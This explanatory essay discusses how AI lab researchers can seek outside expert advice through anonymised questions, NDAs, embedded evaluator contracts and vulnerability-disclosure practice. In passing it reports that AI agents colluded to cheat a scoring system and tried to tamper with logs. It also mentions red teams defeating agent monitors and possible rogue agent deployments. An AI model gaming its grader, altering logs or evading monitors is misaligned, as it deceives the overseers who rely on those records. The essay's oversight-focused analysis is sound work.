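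Real people cluster in cities and age groups, which makes them somewhat harder to single out. In *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, Golle (2006) estimated that 63% of Americans could be singled out based on the 2000 census, and 61% based on the 1990 census. These figures are lower than Sweeney's estimate but still cover most Americans. Golle couldn't explain the difference without more detail about how Sweeney had collected and analysed the data.

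Golle also found that making a single fact vaguer makes people much harder to identify. Replacing the full date of birth with the month and year cut the share of people who could be singled out from 63.3% to 4.2%. Using only the year cut it to 0.2%.

Labs are much easier to identify than people because there are so few of them. If each yes-or-no fact halves the number of candidates, it takes about 28 facts to pick out one person among 300 million but only three to pick out one lab among eight. Suppose an anonymous question could have come from any of eight labs. It mentions a very large model, which fits four of them, and a recent change of architecture, which fits two of those. If it also mentions that the training run began last month, a well-informed reader may be able to name the lab. The experts best able to answer such a question are also likely to be the best at guessing where it came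 from.

Hiding the lab's name may not be enough, because the secret may be the method. If a researcher asks an academic whether penalising long reasoning makes models leave out important steps, the academic will probably infer that the lab penalises long reasoning, has seen something worrying and doesn't know the cause. That inference could be wrong, since the researcher may only be considering the method or may have just read about it, and it reveals little if most labs are already known to use the method. But a question about an unpublished method reveals the idea itself and suggests that somebody thinks it is worth trying, even if the academic never learns who asked.

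### Third Opinion

An intermediary can hide who is asking. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit project based in Germany and formerly called OAISIS, runs a service that does this. AIWI's *Third Opinion* describes the service as being for people at the frontier of AI who have seen something worrying at work and want an expert's view on whether their concern is justified. It is free, according to the launch announcement, *Launching Third Opinion*.

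The employee writes a question that contains no confidential information and submits it through Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from. They get login details and have to check back for replies, because the service stores no email addresses. AIWI's staff then help them refine the question, usually on an anonymous call with the camera off, and discuss which experts to approach. Staff recruit experts for each question, and the employee can suggest names or refuse to let the question go to anyone they don't know.

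AIWI's staff therefore see the question first, in its roughest form. They don't need the employee's name or employer, but they ask what type of organisation the employee works for so that they can find independent experts. An expert sees the question only after agreeing not to share it, the answers, or the fact that it came through Third Opinion. AIWI relays answers and follow-up questions between the employee and the experts, and deletes the conversation after 21 days of inactivity.

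AIWI allows experts to let a question inform their own research, reasoning that a good expert was probably already working on something similar, so a stricter promise wouldn't be feasible. That is sensible, but it means the expert's agreement to terms isn't enough to protect a lab's method. The main protection is keeping the method out of the question. AIWI suggests considering whether a knowledgeable colleague who read the question could tell where it came from. This is a good test because a colleague will recognise details that an outsider might miss.

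AIWI illustrates the process with an invented employee, Tom, whose lab doesn't publish its safety test results. Tom first asks, "Should my lab publish their model evals?" After a call with staff, he asks instead what should determine whether labs publish such results, when they should or shouldn't, and what leading labs have done publicly. The new question is less revealing and better, because Tom can compare the answers with facts about his lab that he never has to disclose.

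The service is less suited to ordinary technical advice. AIWI asks users to confirm that they are worried their organisation may be acting against the public interest, though it encourages people who aren't sure to submit anyway. The researcher whose model's chain of thought is thinning may only want to fix a training run. Answers can also take several weeks to gather, and the run may be over by then.

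Third Opinion was still available in July 2026. AIWI's *Supporting frontier AI employees to raise concerns* presents it as a step before seeking legal help, which lets employees talk to lawyers under privilege. AIWI's descriptions of the service don't include the number of users or any real cases, so it is hard to judge how well it works.

### One question in three forms

The researcher would naturally ask the academic something like, "Two weeks ago we started penalising long reasoning in our next model. It has stopped writing down the steps that decide its answers, though it's as accurate as before. Should we drop the penalty?" This reveals the method, its timing, the result and the existence of the model. The researcher could make the question more abstract in stages.

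| Question | What it still gives away | Advice it can get |
|---|---|---|
| "Suppose a developer penalises long reasoning, and the model stops writing down the steps that decide its answers but stays accurate. How could the developer tell whether the penalty is to blame?" | Probably that the lab uses this penalty and has seen this effect; the timing and the model are hidden | A specific experiment, and perhaps a judgement on how likely the penalty is to be the cause |
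| "If a model's reasoning becomes less informative during training but its answers stay accurate, what causes would you check for, and how would you tell them apart?" | A hint that the lab has seen the effect; nothing about its method | A list of likely causes, with a test for each |
| "What should I read on how training affects whether a model's reasoning shows how it reached its answers?" | An interest in a subject that every lab has reason to study | A reading list |

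The first version lets the academic propose a direct test. For example, the researcher could take a copy of the model saved before the penalty began, train it further with and without the penalty, and compare the reasoning. But if the penalty is confidential, the word "suppose" does little to protect it, so the researcher should get permission before asking.

The second version seems the best compromise. The academic might go through the known causes, including pressure to shorten reasoning, and explain what each would look like. The researcher knows which of these the lab has done and can run the right test without telling the academic. This is Tom's technique again, and it fails if the cause is something unusual about the run that the academic would have spotted at once but was never told.

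The second version may also need approval because, although it doesn't mention the penalty, the academic may still guess that an unreleased model has a problem, which could itself be confidential. The third version is safe enough that nobody should need to approve it, but it may well yield only papers the researcher has already read, such as *Monitorability Is Trainable*.

A follow-up question can make a safe question revealing. On hearing the second version, the academic would naturally ask, "Do you penalise length?" If the researcher says yes, they reveal as much as they would have by asking the first version. Declining to answer only that question would also give it away, like the change of subject at the conference. The researcher should decide beforehand not to discuss which causes apply, and ask the academic to assume that any of them might.

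The academic may work out more later, like the lawyer with the divorce case. If the lab releases a model with unusually sparse reasoning six months later, the academic will probably realise what the question was about. By then the model is public and the problem may be too, so the second version of the question will have done the lab little harm. The first version would still reveal the penalty, which the lab may want to keep secret for much longer.

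## Consultation under a non-disclosure agreement

If the academic signs a non-disclosure agreement, the researcher can ask the original question, including the penalty, the timing and samples of the reasoning. The academic can ask follow-up questions and get real answers, and the lab can keep its trade secret. But someone with authority at the lab first has to approve the academic and decide what to show them.

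Agreements with individual advisers seldom become public. The public knows much more about labs' contracts with evaluators, because several evaluators published their terms in 2026. These contracts cover more work than answering a single question, and most are meant to produce a public report as well as advice. They still show which decisions a lab keeps for itself when it gives an outsider access.

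### From selection to publication

The lab first chooses whom to invite, and it can invite nobody. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that neither company would let the UK's AI Security Institute test its new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. If a government institute can lose access this way, an academic can't insist on it.

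In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research (which studies whether models secretly work against their developers), Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of models). An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a lab, with access to internal systems under agreed terms. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. The screening is reasonable, though a company could use the same power to keep out a well-informed critic.

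The lab and the evaluator then agree on the questions, models and dates the work will cover. OpenAI set out its preferences in September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company named four areas for assessors to work on and seven principles for them to follow. One principle gives OpenAI time to fix problems before anyone publishes them.

A narrow review can produce an answer quickly, but it can also exclude the cause of a problem. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that, after the break-in, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to look only at events between July 7 and 13. Redwood Research's web version of the resulting report gives the start date as June 26. If the agents had learned to cheat during training, they would have done so before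 either date.

The next thing to settle is which versions of a model the outside experts can test. For years, outside testers mostly worked on models close to release, though OpenAI has let outsiders test early checkpoints (saved copies of a model in training) since GPT-4. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that testers of its o3 model had received both early checkpoints and the final candidates. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the last checkpoint is too late, because a model can do damage inside the company long before release. It adds that much of the risk depends on the company's own monitors and procedures, and that a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Apollo concluded that final-checkpoint testing could not have caught the Hugging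 Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

The lab usually controls the room and the equipment too. OpenAI gives Transluce's staff devices and a workspace at OpenAI's offices, which makes it harder to remove files. Labs have some reason to take this precaution, because outside organizations can be attacked. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

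If the assessors later need more than the contract gives them, OpenAI decides whether to provide it. But Transluce can publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

### Talking to staff, and the attestation rule

An outsider reading logs can easily miss something that any engineer on the team could explain in a minute. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots.

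Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI approves in advance a list of employees the assessors can talk to. If anyone else contacts the assessors, they have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

Apollo also can't publish information based on conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it (an "attestation" in the contract) or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo explains that if OpenAI declines to attest to something, Apollo can say so and describe how this limits its conclusions (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

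Suppose an engineer mentions over lunch that the team once switched off a monitor for a week. The engineer may have misremembered, or may mean a monitor on a test system that no model was using. Asking the company for a formal statement guards against publishing a mistake. But if the engineer is right and there is no log of it, the company can keep the fact out of the report by declining to confirm it. Readers might learn only that OpenAI wouldn't formally confirm a statement about monitoring.

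Apollo's rule makes more sense for a public report than for advice. An academic helping with the thinning chain of thought needs to hear the engineers' guesses, including the wrong ones, and won't publish any of them. If every remark needed a formal statement first, the consultation would be nearly useless. The rule allows such conversations because it restricts what assessors publish, not what they may hear from approved staff.

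### Redaction, publication and appeals

Before publication, the lab reads the draft and asks for redactions. Apollo's terms let OpenAI remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but don't let it remove material merely because a finding is unfavourable. US government secrecy rules similarly ban officials from classifying information to avoid embarrassment. Transluce's terms allow redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information", which covers nearly everything an embedded assessor sees.

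A ban on redacting bad news is hard to enforce because bad news about an unreleased model is nearly always confidential too. If Apollo found that a model had stopped writing down its real reasoning, OpenAI could ask to remove the details on the grounds that they reveal how it trains models. That might be true, and OpenAI might also want to hide the bad news. Apollo's main protection is the right to explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo describe the conditions and limits of its work, and calls this "meta-transparency" an essential part of the pilot.

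Transluce accepted a stricter limit. Its staff can examine at least one model that exists only inside OpenAI, but they can't publish any results about internal-only models. The public report will therefore omit their findings on the models outsiders know least about. The complete version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the same committee. It can also go directly to the committee, which is independent of the executives. This helps if an executive is blocking a finding. But the committee is part of the Foundation's board, so the terms provide no appeal to anyone outside OpenAI's structure.

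Other arrangements in 2026 gave evaluators different rights.

| Arrangement | What the outsiders can see | What the company controls | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | The most capable internal models, their raw reasoning, and private facts about how each company uses and monitors AI | Release of its own non-public information; the option to leave silently before approving any | An industry-wide report that no company had the right to approve |
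| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like access for six METR staff | Narrow redactions | Reports that Anthropic can't veto |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Scope, the staff list, attestation and redaction of confidential information | Two reports, with an account of their limits |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and many transcripts | Who takes part, extra access, and redaction of non-public information | A report on released models only |
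| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Choice of the run, resources, and redaction of confidential information | Findings after redaction |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models | The agreed scope, and redaction of confidential information | Some findings as the work proceeds; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

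Anthropic's terms look the most generous. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), the company compared METR's six staff to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. But it gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish, so METR's terms aren't typical of what it offers outsiders.

The companies mostly don't pay for this work. METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies have given it access and free use of their models. Transluce isn't accepting payment for its pilot either, and OpenAI covers the computing costs. Goodfire's pilot is the closest of the four to a consultation, since its purpose is to help OpenAI's own researchers monitor and debug training runs. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like ordinary contract work.

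### What private access revealed

METR's Hugging Face investigation shows how much outsiders can learn in a few days inside a company. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. Their report was 91 pages long, compared with 37 for OpenAI's own.

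In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments had used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had found a general way to cheat on their test. They then spent days working together to get the scoring system to accept the results, and some tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI had already disclosed the message board at a security conference on August 5. The investigators added an outside account of how the agents had cooperated and what they had been trying to achieve.

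A security team trying to prevent a repeat might concentrate on protecting passwords if it knew only that agents had stolen login details. If the team knew that the agents had organised a long joint effort to fool a scoring system, it would also look at how the company sets and grades its tests.

The investigation was still small for such a large incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR said in July that a thorough inquiry would need: the ability to run every model involved, full transcripts or the environments needed to reconstruct events, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data for similar behaviour. Six days would hardly be enough for all that. One reader, commenting on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, objected that OpenAI had imposed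 "extremely restrictive terms" and then taken full credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after an American air crash. But according to the METR report's redaction statement, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise.

For a review in March 2026, Anthropic gave METR a version of its sabotage risk report that included passages missing from the public text, which let METR compare the two. In October, METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report, and in November it reviewed the section on automated research.

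An outsider who reads only the public version of such a report can't tell whether the missing passages would have changed their view. A company may have good reason to omit some passages. For example, details of what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. The omitted evidence also doesn't always count against the company. But outsiders can't correct for what they haven't seen, so an expert who advises on a lab's monitoring from public documents alone could give confident but wrong advice.

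Some tests are impossible without inside access. In two exercises, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, outsiders spent three weeks trying to defeat the company's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. Both groups found new vulnerabilities, even though the engineers who built the systems had presumably tried to break them too.

Private access also let METR study several companies together, which no single company could have done because none has access to the others' internal information. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four companies provided internal models and private information about how they used and monitored them. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It didn't think the agents had the means to make such a deployment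 very hard to stop, but it expected this to change within months.

### The disputes over OpenAI's pilots

In September 2026, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's November pilots don't provide it, and Transluce states that its own access isn't comparable. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had dismissed the month before, wrote on X that Altman's pledge had been "an awkward overpromise" which the company now wanted to abandon quietly. Korbak has a personal quarrel with OpenAI, but Transluce's description of its terms supports him on this point.

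OpenAI replied that the pilots are a beginning. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on frontier assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. A spokesperson told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details.

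Von Arx complained that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. A company has decent reasons to keep outsiders out of its Slack, which probably also contains personal messages and plans for unrelated products, but it could address most of these concerns by opening only the channels relevant to the assessment. Without access to any channels, assessors have to guess which questions to ask and may never hear about a worry that staff have been discussing for weeks.

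The dispute over the scope of Apollo's audit is more serious. Apollo planned to put six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine four claims: that training hadn't encouraged models to subvert their developers, that strong tests couldn't draw out such behaviour, that models hadn't attempted it during internal use, and that reasoning behind it would be detectable. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said in early December that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training".

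OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, said this mischaracterised the *initial* access OpenAI had intended to give, and that he was disappointed by an attempt to influence a decision while talks continued. The finance chief, Sarah Friar, told Axios that the company had "walked the walk" on safety.

Chen could be right that OpenAI always meant to start small, since it had announced a two-stage assessment. But for the first stage alone, it promised "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints", along with training data, monitoring systems and researchers to explain them. One part of one model's training doesn't seem to fit that description. If OpenAI plans to add the rest later, it could largely settle the dispute by publishing a timetable; otherwise, Apollo has the better case.

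The amount of access affects which answers Apollo can give. Suppose a model's training has ten parts and Apollo sees one. A single clear case of training that rewarded subversion would disprove OpenAI's first claim. If Apollo finds none, it has shown nothing about the other nine parts, and almost nothing about how the model behaves in internal use. Nightingale wrote in a memo that the access offered was insufficient to assess the claims within Apollo's scope, and that seems right based on Meinke's account of the access.

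EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo had said before the dispute began that the pilot's terms fell short of its standard for a credible embedded evaluation. In September, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned that such evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. Apollo presumably accepted the pilot anyway because it hoped to get better terms later. The talks were still going on as of December 5.

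### Can an evaluator who depends on the lab be independent?

Refusing payment from labs removes one source of pressure on METR. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't need a lab's money to survive. But it can't do much of its work without the labs' cooperation, and any lab can decline to invite it back.

METR has been unusually open about how this affects it. It wrote in the *Frontier Risk Report* that it had offered companies a silent exit, partly to maintain good working relationships, and had set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by the report's conclusions. A reader commenting on the summary wrote that the evaluator needs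 the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

The silent exit worries me-too readers of such reports most, or should, because it can distort the whole picture.

Suppose six companies join an exercise and two leave after reading their private reports. The public sees a report on four and can't tell that anyone left. If the two left because their results were bad, the industry looks safer than it is. This may not have happened in METR's pilot, but under the pilot's terms, the public wouldn't have known if it had.

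METR's record with Anthropic is evidence to the contrary. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covered an earlier risk report, METR noted that Anthropic had based its judgement of a model's research abilities mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff. Anthropic still announced employee-like access for METR in October, so METR evidently hadn't lost its place by pointing out this thin evidence. This is only one company, and outsiders can't count the criticisms that evaluators decided not to make.

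An evaluator's dependence on a lab for future work probably does less harm to private advice than to public reports. Published criticism can embarrass the lab, so an evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to soften it. A private warning gives the lab a chance to fix the problem first, so the same evaluator has a reason to be right. This reasoning fails if the managers who choose the experts mainly want reassurance, because they can pick advisers who tend to provide it. The advice will then be biased even if every adviser believes it.

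An expert's dependence on the lab is therefore a modest worry for the researcher whose model's chain of thought is thinning, because the researcher wants to know what is wrong with the run and can test the answer. It is a bigger worry if managers later cite the expert's opinion as proof that the model is safe.

### When the question lies outside the contract

Suppose the researcher's lab has signed terms like those between OpenAI and Apollo. Apollo's fourth claim, about whether reasoning would be detectable, is closely related to the researcher's problem, and the assessors working in the same building may know a lot about it. But the researcher isn't on the approved list, and the contract doesn't cover this model.

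If the researcher writes to an assessor anyway, the assessor has to involve the lab before discussing anything substantive. This does little harm when the question is technical, since the researcher needs the lab's permission in any case. It is much riskier for an employee who thinks a manager is hiding a problem, because the company would learn that the employee had contacted the assessor. Such an employee shouldn't treat an embedded assessor as a confidential adviser.

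Assessors may also have good reason to refuse to help repair a training run. If they then judge whether the training was sound, they are partly judging their own advice. Accountants face the same conflict when they audit books they helped to prepare. Goodfire's arrangement is better suited to a request for help because its main purpose is to give OpenAI's researchers findings they can use.

Adding one model or one question to the contract's scope should still take less work than finding a new expert, because the lab has already vetted these people and given them secure devices, and it has a contact who handles requests. But until the lab agrees to the addition, the contract doesn't permit the employee to discuss it with them.

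Employees can start official consultations themselves. The *Frontier Risk Report* mentions that an Anthropic employee initiated an embedded exercise, separate from the main project, in which METR tested the company's defences. The collaboration was authorised, and METR later published some of the findings.

If only the academic can answer the question, the lab can write a narrow agreement covering that question alone. It might let the academic use a lab laptop to read a description of the length penalty and twenty samples of reasoning about public maths problems, only to explain why the reasoning has become sparser. The academic would want the agreement to state that they may keep working in the field and publishing their own ideas. A dated note of what they already knew would help protect them if they later published something similar.

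A specific agreement like this protects the researcher too. It names the recipient and lists the material, so nobody can later claim that the lab had approved only the general project. Its main drawback is delay, because a training run continues while lawyers work on the agreement. A lab could avoid most of the delay by signing agreements with a few academics in advance, so that only the list of materials needs approval when a question comes up.

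## Coordinated vulnerability disclosure and its deadlines

Security researchers often give dangerous secrets to companies they have no contract with. Someone who finds a flaw in a web browser can report it to the maker, keep quiet until a fix is ready, and then publish the details. This practice, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, avoids the delay of negotiating an NDA. It has also been used long enough to show when secrets are kept and how they leak.

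### From private report to publication

The finder first sends the software's maker (the "vendor") a private report with enough detail to reproduce the flaw. The vendor's engineers confirm the flaw, work out which versions have it, and write a fix. Meanwhile, everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it secret for an agreed period, called an embargo. When the vendor releases the fix or a deadline passes, the finder or the vendor publishes the details.

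Publishing a vulnerability shows users why they should update and lets other vendors check their own products for the same mistake. It also helps attackers, but the fix reveals much of the same information anyway, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed.

A flaw in shared code may affect dozens of vendors, and the finder may be unable to identify them all or get their attention. A coordinator can take over that work. The best known is CERT/CC, a team at Carnegie Mellon University. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC forwards reports to the affected vendors, negotiates publication dates, and credits the finder unless they prefer otherwise. It also publishes statements from vendors who dispute its assessment. Competing vendors can all deal with CERT/CC because it doesn't sell any of the affected products. According to CERT/CC's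 *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, finders who want action from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, have had to use CISA's own platform since November 17, 2026.

Disclosure deadlines exist because vendors may otherwise delay a fix. Fixing a flaw costs money, and users can't complain about a flaw they don't know exists. CERT/CC normally publishes a vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists. It argues that people who find flaws and see no responsible route to publication often feel they have to go public themselves to make the vendor act.

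Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws in widely used products, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw it reports. Under its *90+30 policy*, if the vendor releases a fix in time, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix, so that users have time to install it. For example, a fix on day 47 leads to publication on day 77. If the vendor has no fix by day 90, Project Zero publishes anyway, unless the vendor asks for a grace period and can finish within 14 more days.

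Since July 2025, Project Zero has also been announcing each report about a week after making it, as a trial. The announcement gives the vendor, the product and the deadline, but no technical details. Willis (2025), who introduced the trial for the team, wanted fixes to reach users sooner. The trial was still running in November 2026, when Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed an Apple flaw reported on October 30, with a deadline of January 28. In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) had mixed feelings about the change. An early announcement puts pressure on the vendor, but it also shows attackers where to look, just as asking an academic about an unpublished method suggests that the method is worth trying.

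The makers of Linux distributions, the packaged versions of Linux that people install, share a private mailing list with much tighter rules. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* sets out those rules.

| | Normal time limit | What can change it | Who else can hear before publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days from the first report | Active attacks, unusually serious or trivial threats, or the need to change a standard | People it trusts who can contribute to a solution, and critical infrastructure sites it believes are at risk |
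| Project Zero | 90 days for a fix, then 30 for users to install it | A 14-day grace period; seven days instead of 90 if attackers are already using the flaw | Everyone, after about a week, but only the vendor, the product and the dates |
| Linux distributions' list | 14 days, and preferably under seven | The finder can propose a shorter embargo | Members' teammates who need the information to deal with the flaw; anyone else only if the finder agrees |

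CERT/CC decides for itself whom to tell, but a member of the Linux list can't even hint at a flaw outside their team without the finder's explicit approval. Teammates must accept the same terms before they are told anything, and can use the information only to protect the distribution's users. Members who accidentally disclose something must urgently tell the finder and the list, investigate, and report how far the information spread.

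Such a short embargo has its own problems. Solar Designer (2023), in *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel, again*, quoted a former member, Johannes Segitz of SUSE, who considered the 14-day limit the list's major problem. Segitz accepted that it is hard to keep a secret for longer, but said people got round the limit by telling others first and notifying the list late. The official embargo then looks short because most of the real embargo took place before the list was notified, under whatever rules those people had agreed.

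### The DNS flaw of 2008

In early 2008, Dan Kaminsky, who tested systems for the security company IOActive, found a flaw in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. A server looking up an address would accept a reply only if it carried the right transaction number. There were only about 65,000 possible numbers, so an attacker could guess the right one and reply first with a false address. Users who typed in their bank's name could then reach a copy of the bank's website run by criminals.

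The weakness was in the design of DNS, so it affected products from many vendors. Kaminsky consulted Paul Vixie, a DNS expert, and they arranged a meeting at Microsoft's headquarters on March 31. Representatives of 16 vendors came, according to *The man who changed Internet security* (Vamosi, 2008). Some people were on planes to the meeting before they knew what the bug was, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet*. The vendors agreed to release their fixes together on July 8, 99 days after the meeting.

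*Dan Kaminsky Reveals DNS Flaw At Black Hat* (Claburn, 2008) reported that more than 80 vendors were taking part by the day of the release. The fixes left the weakness in the design but made servers vary a second number as well, which cut an attacker's chance per guess from about one in 65,000 to one in two billion. Kaminsky considered this imperfect but good enough to start with.

Kaminsky planned to withhold the technical details until August 6, when he was due to speak at the Black Hat security conference, and asked other researchers not to speculate in the meantime. Many were hearing about the flaw for the first time, and some thought he was exaggerating an old problem to advertise his talk. Thomas Ptacek of the security firm Matasano was the most vocal critic. After Kaminsky phoned him, Ptacek withdrew his criticism and urged everyone to install the fixes. *Kaminsky's DNS Issue Leaked?*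 (natron, 2008), a post on the Full Disclosure mailing list, said that Matasano had learned about the flaw on conference calls with Kaminsky.

On July 21, another researcher, Halvar Flake, posted a guess about how the attack worked, and Matasano then confirmed it on its blog. By natron's account, Flake had come close and Matasano supplied what he had missed. The firm soon took the post down, but copies were already circulating. Ptacek apologised the same day, saying the post had gone up in error, and *Kaminsky DNS Flaw Details Leaked Accidentally* (Prince, 2008) quotes his admission that the firm had "dropped the ball". The details had stayed secret for 13 of the planned 29 days after the fixes came out.

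Many servers were still exposed. Of those whose operators used a test on Kaminsky's website, 85% were vulnerable on July 8 and 9, and just over half still were on July 25. Operators who ran the test were probably more careful than average, so the share among all servers may have been higher. In late July, attackers changed the entry for Google on an AT&T server so that it led to a page of adverts.

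It is hard to say how much of this was Matasano's fault. Claburn reported that another researcher, Pieter de Boer, had worked out the flaw 51 hours after Kaminsky's announcement. The announcement probably helped de Boer by telling him there was a flaw to find. Attackers could have done the same, so secrecy was already weak protection when Matasano published.

Kaminsky later said he should have told more people. He had kept the group small to prevent leaks, so few independent researchers could vouch for him when he went public. But who was in the group seems to have mattered more than its size. Dozens of vendors kept the secret for more than three months, and a leak would have hurt their customers. Matasano had no DNS product to fix, and its role was to lend credibility to the warning, which it could do on its blog.

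### Spectre and Meltdown

The embargo on Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors, lasted much longer and failed in a different way. Processors save time by predicting which instructions will come next and running them early. If a prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its fast memory, and a malicious program can use those traces to work out private data such as passwords. Most modern computers had at least one of the flaws.

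Jann Horn of Project Zero reported the Meltdown and Spectre flaws to Intel, AMD and Arm, the main processor designers, on June 1, 2017. Other researchers found the same flaws independently that year, and three teams received credit for Meltdown and two for Spectre. Project Zero's 90-day deadline would have expired at the end of August. AMD later told Congress that Project Zero had extended it twice, first to January 3 and then to January 9, 2018.

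Linux developers do most of their work in public, so they couldn't hide their fix for Meltdown. Outsiders noticed a large and oddly urgent change to how Linux protects its memory, with little explanation. On December 26, an AMD engineer wrote on a public mailing list that AMD's chips didn't need the change, and gave a reason that pointed towards the flaw. *The Register* ran a story on January 2. The companies published the next day, six days earlier than planned and 216 days after Horn's first report.

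It is unclear how many people knew by then, but there must have been many, because engineers at chipmakers, large cloud companies and the makers of the main operating systems were writing and testing fixes. The US government did not know. Intel told Congress that it hadn't informed officials before the news broke because it had no sign that anyone was exploiting the flaws. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Intel had told some customers, including Chinese companies, before it told the government.

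CERT/CC learned about the flaws along with the public. Its first advisory recommended replacing the affected processors, which hardly anyone could do, and CERT/CC soon recommended installing updates instead. Smaller cloud companies and some operating-system projects, such as OpenBSD, also had no warning, so they had to start work on the day attackers learned the details.

Intel could reasonably worry that any extra recipient might leak the information. But the largest companies got seven months to prepare, while smaller competitors with equally exposed customers got none. A coordinator with no commercial ties to the chipmakers might have chosen differently. CERT/CC could have prepared better advice if it had learned of the flaws even a week earlier.

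### How secrecy affects patching, and how often others find the flaw

These two cases can't show whether deadlines work in general. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang tried to measure this in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), using records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security website. They compared how quickly vendors released fixes before and after a flaw became public, and found that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment.

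Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vendor has a 1% chance each day of releasing a fix for a secret flaw, so the average wait is 100 days. If publishing the flaw raises the chance to 2.5%, the average wait falls to 40 days. Publication leaves users better off if getting the fix 60 days sooner helps them more than the published details help attackers in the meantime. A deadline aims to gain some of that speed without exposing users, since the vendor knows publication is coming and can avoid most of the harm by releasing the fix first.

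The study doesn't measure that threat directly, and disclosed flaws may differ from secret ones in ways the data don't capture. But it supports the suspicion behind disclosure deadlines that vendors work faster under outside scrutiny.

The value of secrecy also depends on whether anyone else will find the flaw. An embargo protects users completely while it holds if nobody else will, but if an attacker will find the flaw next week, a three-month embargo mostly keeps defenders from learning about it. Two studies from 2017 reached very different estimates of how often someone else finds the same flaw.

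Herr, Schneier and Morris, in *Taking Stock*, examined more than 4,300 flaws in widely used software, including the Chrome and Firefox browsers and the Android phone system. They estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws are discovered independently at least twice within a year. For Android, the figure reached 20% within 90 days.

For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart of RAND had unusual access to more than 200 secret flaws that already had working attack code. They estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of such flaws within a year, and fewer than 1% within 90 days. The flaws and their attack code survived for an average of almost seven years.

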